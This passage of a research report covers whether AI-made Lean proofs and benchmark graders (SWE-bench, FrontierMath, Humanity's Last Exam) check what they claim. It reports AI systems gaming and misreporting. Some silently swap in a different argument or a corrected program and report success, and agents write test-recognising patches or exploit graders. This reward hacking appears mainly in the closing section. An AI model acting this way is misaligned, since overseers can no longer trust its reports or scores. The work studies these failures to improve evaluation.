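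Buzzard's definition is short enough to check at a glance, but some statements need definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To know what Axiom proved, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

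He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this only helps with errors that make the theorem false. If the list included too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and we could not detect the mistake from a successful proof.

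### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had given about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, which produced the results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release covered 372 of the problems, with full solutions to 63% of these and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

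The Xena Project counts 722 papers, while Eigner and colleagues count 719, in 372 families. The difference is probably due to the three papers OpenAI withdrew within days. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 main results had Lean formalisations, about 42% of 719, and Leech and colleagues also give 42%. Buzzard gives about 45% for papers with any Lean code, though the 290 formalised theorems he then discusses would be 40% of 722.

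The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Formalising the three papers might have exposed the error, unless the AI system formalising them had worked around the problem without mentioning it.

On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 formalised theorems, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Assuming that a paper's main theorem has been checked because it comes with Lean code would therefore be wrong about one time in eight. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. He notes that OpenAI never said the code covered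 every main theorem, and his impression is that it published before some formalisations were finished.

For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the statements closely. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A week later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the written papers differ from their formal versions, sometimes significantly.

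### Mismatches in benchmarks

Researchers test AI theorem provers on benchmarks such as miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems that people have translated into formal statements. A prover's score is the share of statements it proves. If a translation is wrong, the prover can raise its score by proving the statement without solving the original problem.

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audits the proofs that the makers of three leading provers released. The software lists the axioms behind each proof, searches for banned tactics, tries to refute the formal statement, and scores how well that statement matches the informal problem. The refutation step would quickly have caught Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

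All 635 proofs from two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, passed the audit of the proofs themselves. None contained `sorry` or used extra axioms other than those needed to trust Lean's compiler. Under a stricter standard that also disallows those axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The other eleven used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without a kernel check.

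The proofs for DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems were valid, but about one in seven may be of something other than the intended problem. The software flagged 15.2% of the formal statements as not matching the informal problem. It uses a language model to judge how close two texts are in meaning, so it may be wrong about any particular problem. But the overall rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in a separate project called ReForm.

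The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### A wrong argument with a correct formal proof

So far, the question has been whether the right theorem has a proof. A formal proof can also establish exactly the right theorem while the written argument that came with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that

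p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a "proof" that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, the factorisation gives −1, but p(0) = 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1.

They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It instead returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is non-negative for x ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check of the written argument would believe its false factorisation.

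A formal proof produced by an AI system can differ from the written proof it started from. The system usually drafts a Lean version of the written proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only that the final version proves the theorem, so the system can succeed by repairing a bad argument or swapping in a different one. If the written argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

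An AI system can test a different program from the one it was given. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a case in which an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

### One derivative too many

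Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. In 2026, OpenAI settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a long written proof together with Lean code.

One lemma in the written proof takes an equation built from a function F and bounds the first m derivatives of its solution in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

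The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, the size of the wave at k shrinks like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the solution removes m of those powers, and solving the equation removes one more, leaving 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite when the exponent is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent 4 instead, so it needs a fifth.

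The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because Lean checked the whole chain of reasoning using its own version of the lemma, and F has derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the lemma printed in the paper, so a mathematician who wanted to reuse it for a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the written proof.

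Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound involving the pressure. The written bound depends on a measure of the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean proof uses a different argument that avoids a result the paper cites from the literature. Its bound is stronger than the paper's in one way, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

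When asked about the two passages, GPT-6 Astra Ultra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. The prompts already mentioned a suspected mistranslation, so the model did not discover the problems independently. But it cited specific lines of code, which anyone can look up.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They complain that people may skip the usual peer review of that proof, thinking Lean has already done it.

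### Who needs the argument to match

Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *argument-faithful* if it has statement fidelity and follows the author's route to the result. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only statement fidelity. Authors who want to check their own proof, and anyone who plans to learn from it or borrow its methods, also need argument fidelity.

A long paper contains many statements, and the formal versions may match some of them but not others. For someone who wants to cite a single lemma, that lemma is the claim, and a formal proof of the main theorem is not much help if it used a different lemma.

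A formal proof can also be correct but use a different argument from the written one. In another example from Bastounis and colleagues, the theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates so that everything off the diagonal is zero. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct, and the Lean one is shorter. It is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a teacher check the coordinate change in the written proof.

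Bastounis and colleagues argue that mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expect the ideas in a proof to be useful elsewhere. A formal proof that nobody can follow would settle the question without giving them those ideas. It would be worse if people accepted a wrong written proof because of a correct formal one, since they would learn the wrong ideas from it. Bastounis and colleagues also worry that AI companies would train future models on papers containing such proofs.

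### What no program can decide

Their paper also contains a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Suppose p is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial if r exists. But the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so for this polynomial there is no N or r for the remark to describe.

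Lean can accept a translation of a claim even when the claim refers to a number that does not exist. The function `sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` on an empty set therefore sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean proves that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true even though the author's r does not exist.

By the theorem, once there are at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide for every polynomial whether N exists. This would be true even if the program could use a perfect solver for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the problem harder, without limit. So no AI translator can always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none is possible.

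This result covers every possible input and does not measure how often such definitions appear in real papers. In the example above, one line of algebra settles whether N exists. A translator could also answer "undecided" when it cannot tell, or add "suppose that N exists" as a hypothesis for the author to justify. The limit applies to any mechanical procedure, including a person following fixed rules. Lean's check of the formal theorem remains valid whether or not anyone can tell what the textbook meant.

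The practical evidence of mistranslation therefore comes from mismatches that people have found by reading. The theorem shows only that no automatic method can fix the problem perfectly.

### Ways to check the match

The most reliable remedy is for experts to agree on a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean does this for a public leaderboard of hard problems. People carefully review each new problem once, and comparator then automatically checks every submitted solution. Most of the problems need only Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of extra set-up. A vetted statement of Lech's conjecture, for example, would have shown at once that OpenAI's Lean code proved something else. This approach works less well for a new paper, whose statements nobody has had time to vet, and it does not check the lemmas inside a proof.

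Some users write the statement themselves and leave only the proof to the AI. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* uses as little AI help as possible for the main statement, so that any errors in it are honest slips rather than attempts to cheat.

Another remedy is *back-translation*, where someone turns the formal statement back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. This can expose a missing step. Eigner and colleagues used MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic computation, to try to show that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. MATLAB could not prove this directly, so an AI agent wrote code to check the six possible remainders of n on division by 6. The back-translation showed that MATLAB had checked the six cases but not that they cover every n, which was stated only in a code comment.

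But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the back-translation also has to be faithful. It is least useful when the formal and informal statements use the same words but follow different conventions. Anyone who translates `sInf` as "the smallest" will reproduce the textbook's sentence exactly and miss the problem. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem also seems correct when translated back, unless the reader remembers that 0 is a natural number in Lean.

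*Perturbation tests* change one hypothesis or number at a time and run the check again. In a correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, changing n ≥ 3 to n ≥ 2 should make the proof fail, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the proof still passed, the condition on n would have no effect. The same method exposes the `sInf` trick, because the proof passes with any polynomial and so cannot depend on whether N exists.

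A failed check is harder to interpret, because the changed statement may be true but need a different proof. Changing m + 5 to m + 4 in the Navier–Stokes code would break the Lean proof, even though the written paper gives an argument for m + 4. Perturbing the statement also does little to test whether the written argument is right. In the polynomial example, dropping the condition x ≥ −1 makes the theorem false, since p(−2) = −9, so the Lean proof would fail as it should, but the written proof would still contain the wrong factorisation.

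With software, people can also run the original program and its formal model on the same inputs and compare the results. One of the writers of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* did this with colleagues for GossipSub, a messaging protocol, using hand-written and randomly generated tests. Such tests can miss differences, but they compare the model with the real program rather than a description of it.

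### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues combine several of these methods in a *fidelity audit*. The auditor, who may be an AI system, first records each claim in the author's own words and lists every reading of anything ambiguous. After that, nobody may add a hypothesis, loosen a tolerance or repair the author's argument without a person's approval.

The auditor sees only the fixed claims, the source text and the finished artefacts, so that it does not simply repeat the reasoning of whoever built them. It works out which artefact checks which claim and compares its answer with the builders' own account. It also looks for gaps such as `sorry` and default values such as the one in `sInf`, reads each artefact back into ordinary language, and runs perturbation tests. Then it logs every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts for each claim. The examples in this table apply their definitions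 to cases from this report:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The checks found no difference from the claim | Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, judged as a statement |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The polynomial with the wrong factorisation |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Lean code for a corollary of the paper on Lech's conjecture |
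| Undecided | Nobody can yet say whether the two match | A maximum of "0.37", until the author says whether it is rounded |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correct statement whose proof still contains `sorry` |

If more than one verdict applies, the most serious one counts. "Statement changed" is the most serious because a reader would take the result as an answer to the author's question. For each mismatch, a person then decides whether to try again, accept it with a label, change the claim openly, or stop and list the gaps.

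The audit is a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown how well it works. Eigner and colleagues ran their proof tools on two short claims but did not run the audit on those claims. They have not measured how many mismatches it finds, or whether it does better than a careful reader. In their current system, the same AI model writes the formal versions, the back-translations and the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way in all three. They suggest repeating some audits with a different model or a human reviewer, and testing the method on claims where the right verdict is already known.

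They also warn against treating agreement between tools as evidence that the checked statement matches the author's claim. If three tools receive the same misreading of the claim, all three can correctly confirm it. The result will then look especially trustworthy, and only someone who knows what the author meant will notice the mistake.

### Libraries written by AI

A mismatch in a shared library can spread further than one in a single paper. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one wrongly translated statement in Mathlib could undermine everything built on it. The later theorems would still follow from the formal definitions, but might not mean what mathematicians think.

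In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing a library of 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines. They had checked that the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems. Lean users soon disputed the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the researchers reported having formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder and found that the parts the system had proved seemed to be exactly the parts already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' reports, not a systematic audit, but they show that approval by AI checkers was not enough.

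Avigad and colleagues, all experienced Lean users, respond to calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They like the goal and are generally optimistic about AI, but think a rushed effort could do lasting damage. A bad library would waste money and discourage good research, and its failure could make it hard to try again.

They argue in part that correctness is often not the point. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalised it, so in their view the 13 million lines are valuable only if people can use them for something else, and they expect little such use. They contrast this with Navier–Stokes, where the result was new and the formal proof removed most of the doubt about it, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

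They also describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise sphere-packing results that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI-written code for the eight-dimensional case but found it easier to throw it away and start again. The team still used plenty of AI help to write the new version.

Avigad and colleagues regard choosing definitions as part of doing mathematics. People who formalise a subject by hand often find that they can make a concept more elegant or better suited to its uses, which benefits the whole library. A system that translates each definition unchanged, or invents whatever gets the next proof to compile, misses these improvements. Avigad and colleagues want a coordinated effort to build a large, high-quality library that people and AI systems can both work with. Experts check definitions before they enter Mathlib, which is why Buzzard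 trusts them. This checking is also why Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. The AI-written library behind Axiom's proof defines all of them, but perhaps nobody has read those definitions carefully.

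## Test suites and answer keys as graders

Most AI benchmarks set questions or programming tasks rather than asking for formal proofs. They use a *grader*, which is the program, person or model that turns an AI system's output into a score. The most common automatic graders either compare an answer with an answer key or run tests on submitted code. Both are producer-independent, but they can give wrong scores even when nobody is trying to cheat, if the key or the tests contain mistakes or omissions.

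With an answer key, the grader extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal, and compares it with the key. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, avoids most formatting problems by requiring code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the AI system submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number.

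Formulas are harder to compare, because people can write the same expression in many ways. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. They considered asking a language model whether two formulas match, but decided this would add another source of error. Instead, they supplied values for the quantities involved, so that each answer became a number or list of numbers. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version also gives the axion's speed and two possible masses, among other values, and asks for two rates.

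Correct programs for the same task can look completely different, so a coding grader runs the program instead of comparing its text with a model answer. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and an AI system submits this:

`def median(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`

A function meant to return the median sorts the list and returns a middle item. It correctly gives 5 for [5], 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 5 for [9, 7, 1, 3, 5], so it gets full marks if those are the only tests. But the median of an even number of items is normally the average of the middle two, so the function should return 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], and it returns 3. Rerunning the tests would never reveal this error, because every list in them has an odd number of items.

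Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires a particular error message for an empty list, but the task description never mentioned that message, a correct function with different wording will fail.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an *issue* (a bug report or change request) and the *pull request* (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The human-written fix is called the *gold patch*. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

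One of the tasks comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue is that PolyFit, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, does not handle missing data. The AI system gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the edit has broken anything else. A program called a parser then extracts the test results from the log. The task counts as solved only if every test passed, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

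In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a wrong patch from an IBM system that passed the original test. The test only used data in which x and y both had missing values. The patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length, so it stops with an error whenever a value is missing from x alone.

The patch's length check can also miss misaligned pairs. Suppose x is (1, 2, –, 4) and y is (2, –, 6, 8), where a dash marks a missing value. Removing the dashes leaves (1, 2, 4) and (2, 6, 8), which have the same length, so no error appears. But the second pair is now (2, 6), which was never in the data.

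### Tests that accept wrong code

To find weak tests, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra ones for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Two of the researchers examined each case in which the gold patch and an AI system's patch behaved differently on a new test. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. They also found faults in the parser, which for one task had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Together, the new tests and a repaired parser exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passes. Correcting these changed the rank of 24% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 41% of those on Lite.

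Boxi Yu then led a more aggressive search with different collaborators in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They first looked for lines of code that were connected to the fix but that no test ran, and had GPT-5 write tests for them. This step can't help with mistakes like the one in the median function, whose single line runs in every test, so they also had the model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The model's first batch of new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. Covering the untested lines raised this only to 198, and adding the tests written to catch the wrong fixes raised it to 251.

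The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

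We can use the top system's scores to estimate how often the original tests accepted incorrect patches. It passed 394 of the 500 tasks, and 311 of those remained passes under the new verdicts. If the new verdicts are right, it had failed to solve 189 tasks, and the original tests accepted its patch on 83 of them. That is a false acceptance rate of 44% on a benchmark whose tasks engineers had checked by hand.

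The new tests can also be wrong. The researchers read them, found 53 tasks where a test required a detail specific to the gold patch, and corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. Other rejections are debatable. One task involves changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, and 25 patches failed the new test because they did not convert a numeric password to text first. Yu and colleagues call the missing conversion a bug. However, the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably reply that passwords should be text to begin with.

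A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into an AI model's training data, and ran each beside the gold patch on further inputs. In 169 cases (19.4%), the two patches gave different results on behavior the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these patches wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless, for instance because only the order of the results differed, and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the AI's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A second AI reviewer was stricter, and counting every patch that either reviewer called wrong raises the figure from 6.9% to 10.5%, though no person checked either reviewer's labels.

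Rajan's rate is lower than the one from SWE-ABS partly because the two studies used different tasks and patches, and partly because his reviewer could judge a difference acceptable. Some of the wrong fixes he found look like reward hacking, since they contain code that recognises the test. He also found that AI models often write bad tests. Of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites, 61.9% failed on the gold patch. Running each new test on the gold patch catches this kind of mistake, but it doesn't catch a test that only the gold patch can pass.

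### Tests that reject correct code

Looking again at patches that passed cannot reveal correct work that the tests rejected. OpenAI therefore looked at failures, and its findings were one reason it gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

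- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task asks a tool that draws diagrams of code to take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One issue reports that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. The human developer had fixed two other problems in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three.
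- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit found flaws in 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the 362 unaudited tasks have no flaws. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5–10%. If the 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and OpenAI thinks it had seen the answers. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. This makes over-specific tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where an equally good programmer would fail.

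OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, five to a task, separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

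If 30% of tasks are broken and the best model passes 80%, the model must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, more than twice the share the AI agents reported. SWE-ABS also found evidence of weak tests. Its stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder tasks did not come with better tests.

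Both weaknesses, rejecting correct solutions and accepting incorrect ones, have the same cause. A developer writes tests for a pull request to check that one particular change works, so the tests don't need to accept every other correct solution or catch mistakes the developer didn't make. They need to do both when a benchmark uses them to grade code written by others.

Several groups have since tried to repair SWE-bench Pro. Rajan mentions SWE-Bench Pro Verified, one of several projects that strengthen tests or correct undeserved passes. He also reports that engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2, or about 50 minutes for each task they changed.

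### Would the maintainers accept it?

Even a perfect test suite would only establish that the code behaves correctly, but the people who maintain a project also have to work with the code afterwards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's decision on whether to *merge* the code (add it to the project).

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of these four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had problems with formatting or type annotations, and one did not do what the task asked. The researchers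 estimated that pull requests that passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work each. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

That study was small, and its reviewers did not work on the projects. In the follow-up, METR (2026) hired four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%.

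METR treats that 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers, so a model whose patches they accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded the patches than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

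The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the issue, it broke something else, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases the tests wrongly accepted the patch, but nobody designed them to detect poor code. METR's result therefore doesn't mean that half of the patches that passed the tests don't work. Passing the tests is much better evidence that a patch fixes the issue than that it is ready to merge.

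The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AI systems, which had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment. The maintainers may have recognised some of the gold patches. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway.

METR found far fewer false rejections than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a patch worth accepting for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where over-strict tests would be most common. A maintainer may also reject a working patch because of its style, so METR's figure probably misses some patches that fixed the issue.

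### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key is an expert's attestation. The grader applies it automatically to every system it marks, along with any mistakes the expert made.

In TheoPhysEval, mistakes in the answer key initially lowered the score of the best system, GPT-6 Astra with web access. Chandra and colleagues examined several of its apparent errors and consulted the physicists who had set the problems. The physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected answer agreed with the model's. Each mistake had lowered the model's initial score by two percentage points. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

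The problem that Astra still failed may be unfair. No system solved it. It asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involves some wordplay on the question's terms. The wording of two other problems left a choice of conventions open. The researchers noticed this after the final runs and changed the key to accept the choices the systems had made. A future system that makes another reasonable choice could still be marked wrong.

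Corrections of this kind start when a strong system disagrees with the key. If the system and the expert make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks the key. Such a match is unlikely by chance when the answer is a long decimal, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the key and a system's answer could share a mistake.

Errors in the key also limit how high a meaningful score can be. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores 95%. A system that scores 97% must have matched some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because they were in its training data.

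Real answer keys have turned out to be much worse than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were small but critical, and correcting them raised scores across the board without changing the rankings much.

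*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. Outside experts reviewed each question, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions, approving 668 questions unchanged and revising 1,143. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect the score. On questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, the models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14% to 52%. Scores on the whole exam typically rose by 7 to 10 points.

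The seven models in the results table kept the same order after the corrections, whereas SWE-ABS changed the position of all 30 systems it retested. This is probably because a wrong answer key lowers the score of every system that gets the question right, while weak tests give the most help to systems that write careless code. A bad key may therefore be less of a problem than weak tests for ranking models, but both are a problem for measuring how much a model can do.

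Zhai and colleagues' corrections are attestations too, and some are debatable. One corrected answer concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. Either answer is defensible, depending on whether the question is about the algorithm or real hardware.

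The reviewers could not settle the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam. Some depend on unstated assumptions, and the experts disagreed on others. A grader that uses the original key still marks every answer to these questions as right or wrong.

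## Protecting an automated check from the work it grades

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. A gap in a test suite does limited damage if whoever does the work ignores it. But training rewards an AI model for whatever the grader accepts, and a search program tries answers until one passes, so both tend to find the gaps. An AI agent that can run commands may even be able to change the files or programs that produce its score.

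The earlier checker passes 95% of right work and 2% of wrong work. When 10% of submissions are right, about 84% of what it accepts is right. If training or search raises the false acceptance rate from 2% to 20%, then out of 1,000 submissions, 95 right ones still pass, but so do 180 wrong ones. The share of accepted work that is right falls to 95 out of 275, or about 35%. If the false acceptance rate reached 100%, that share would be about 10%, roughly the same as accepting everything unchecked.

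In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted answers close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, the grader's false acceptance rate was nearly 100%. The grader had not changed, but the models had learned to give the kind of wrong answer it accepted.

A more capable producer can have a similar effect without any further training. Rajan asked two AI models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaves differently from the human fix on 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions and tests, averaged 57.8% over three runs. A figure for how easily a benchmark can be fooled is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model attacked it.

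Models also do this without being asked. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found cases of agents looking up solutions and gaming the grader. People confirmed each successful case that Hamin and Edelman reported.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed weaknesses of this kind in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The attackers were three leading AI models that could not see the grader's code. Another model judged whether each passing attempt was a hack, and the researchers found no mistakes in the first 49 flagged environments they checked by hand, across five benchmarks. An earlier paper by several of the same people, *Hardening Agent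 Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports only 13 of 89. Both papers give the same total of 3,632 successful attacks, so they probably counted environments differently.

### Conditions for trusting the verdict

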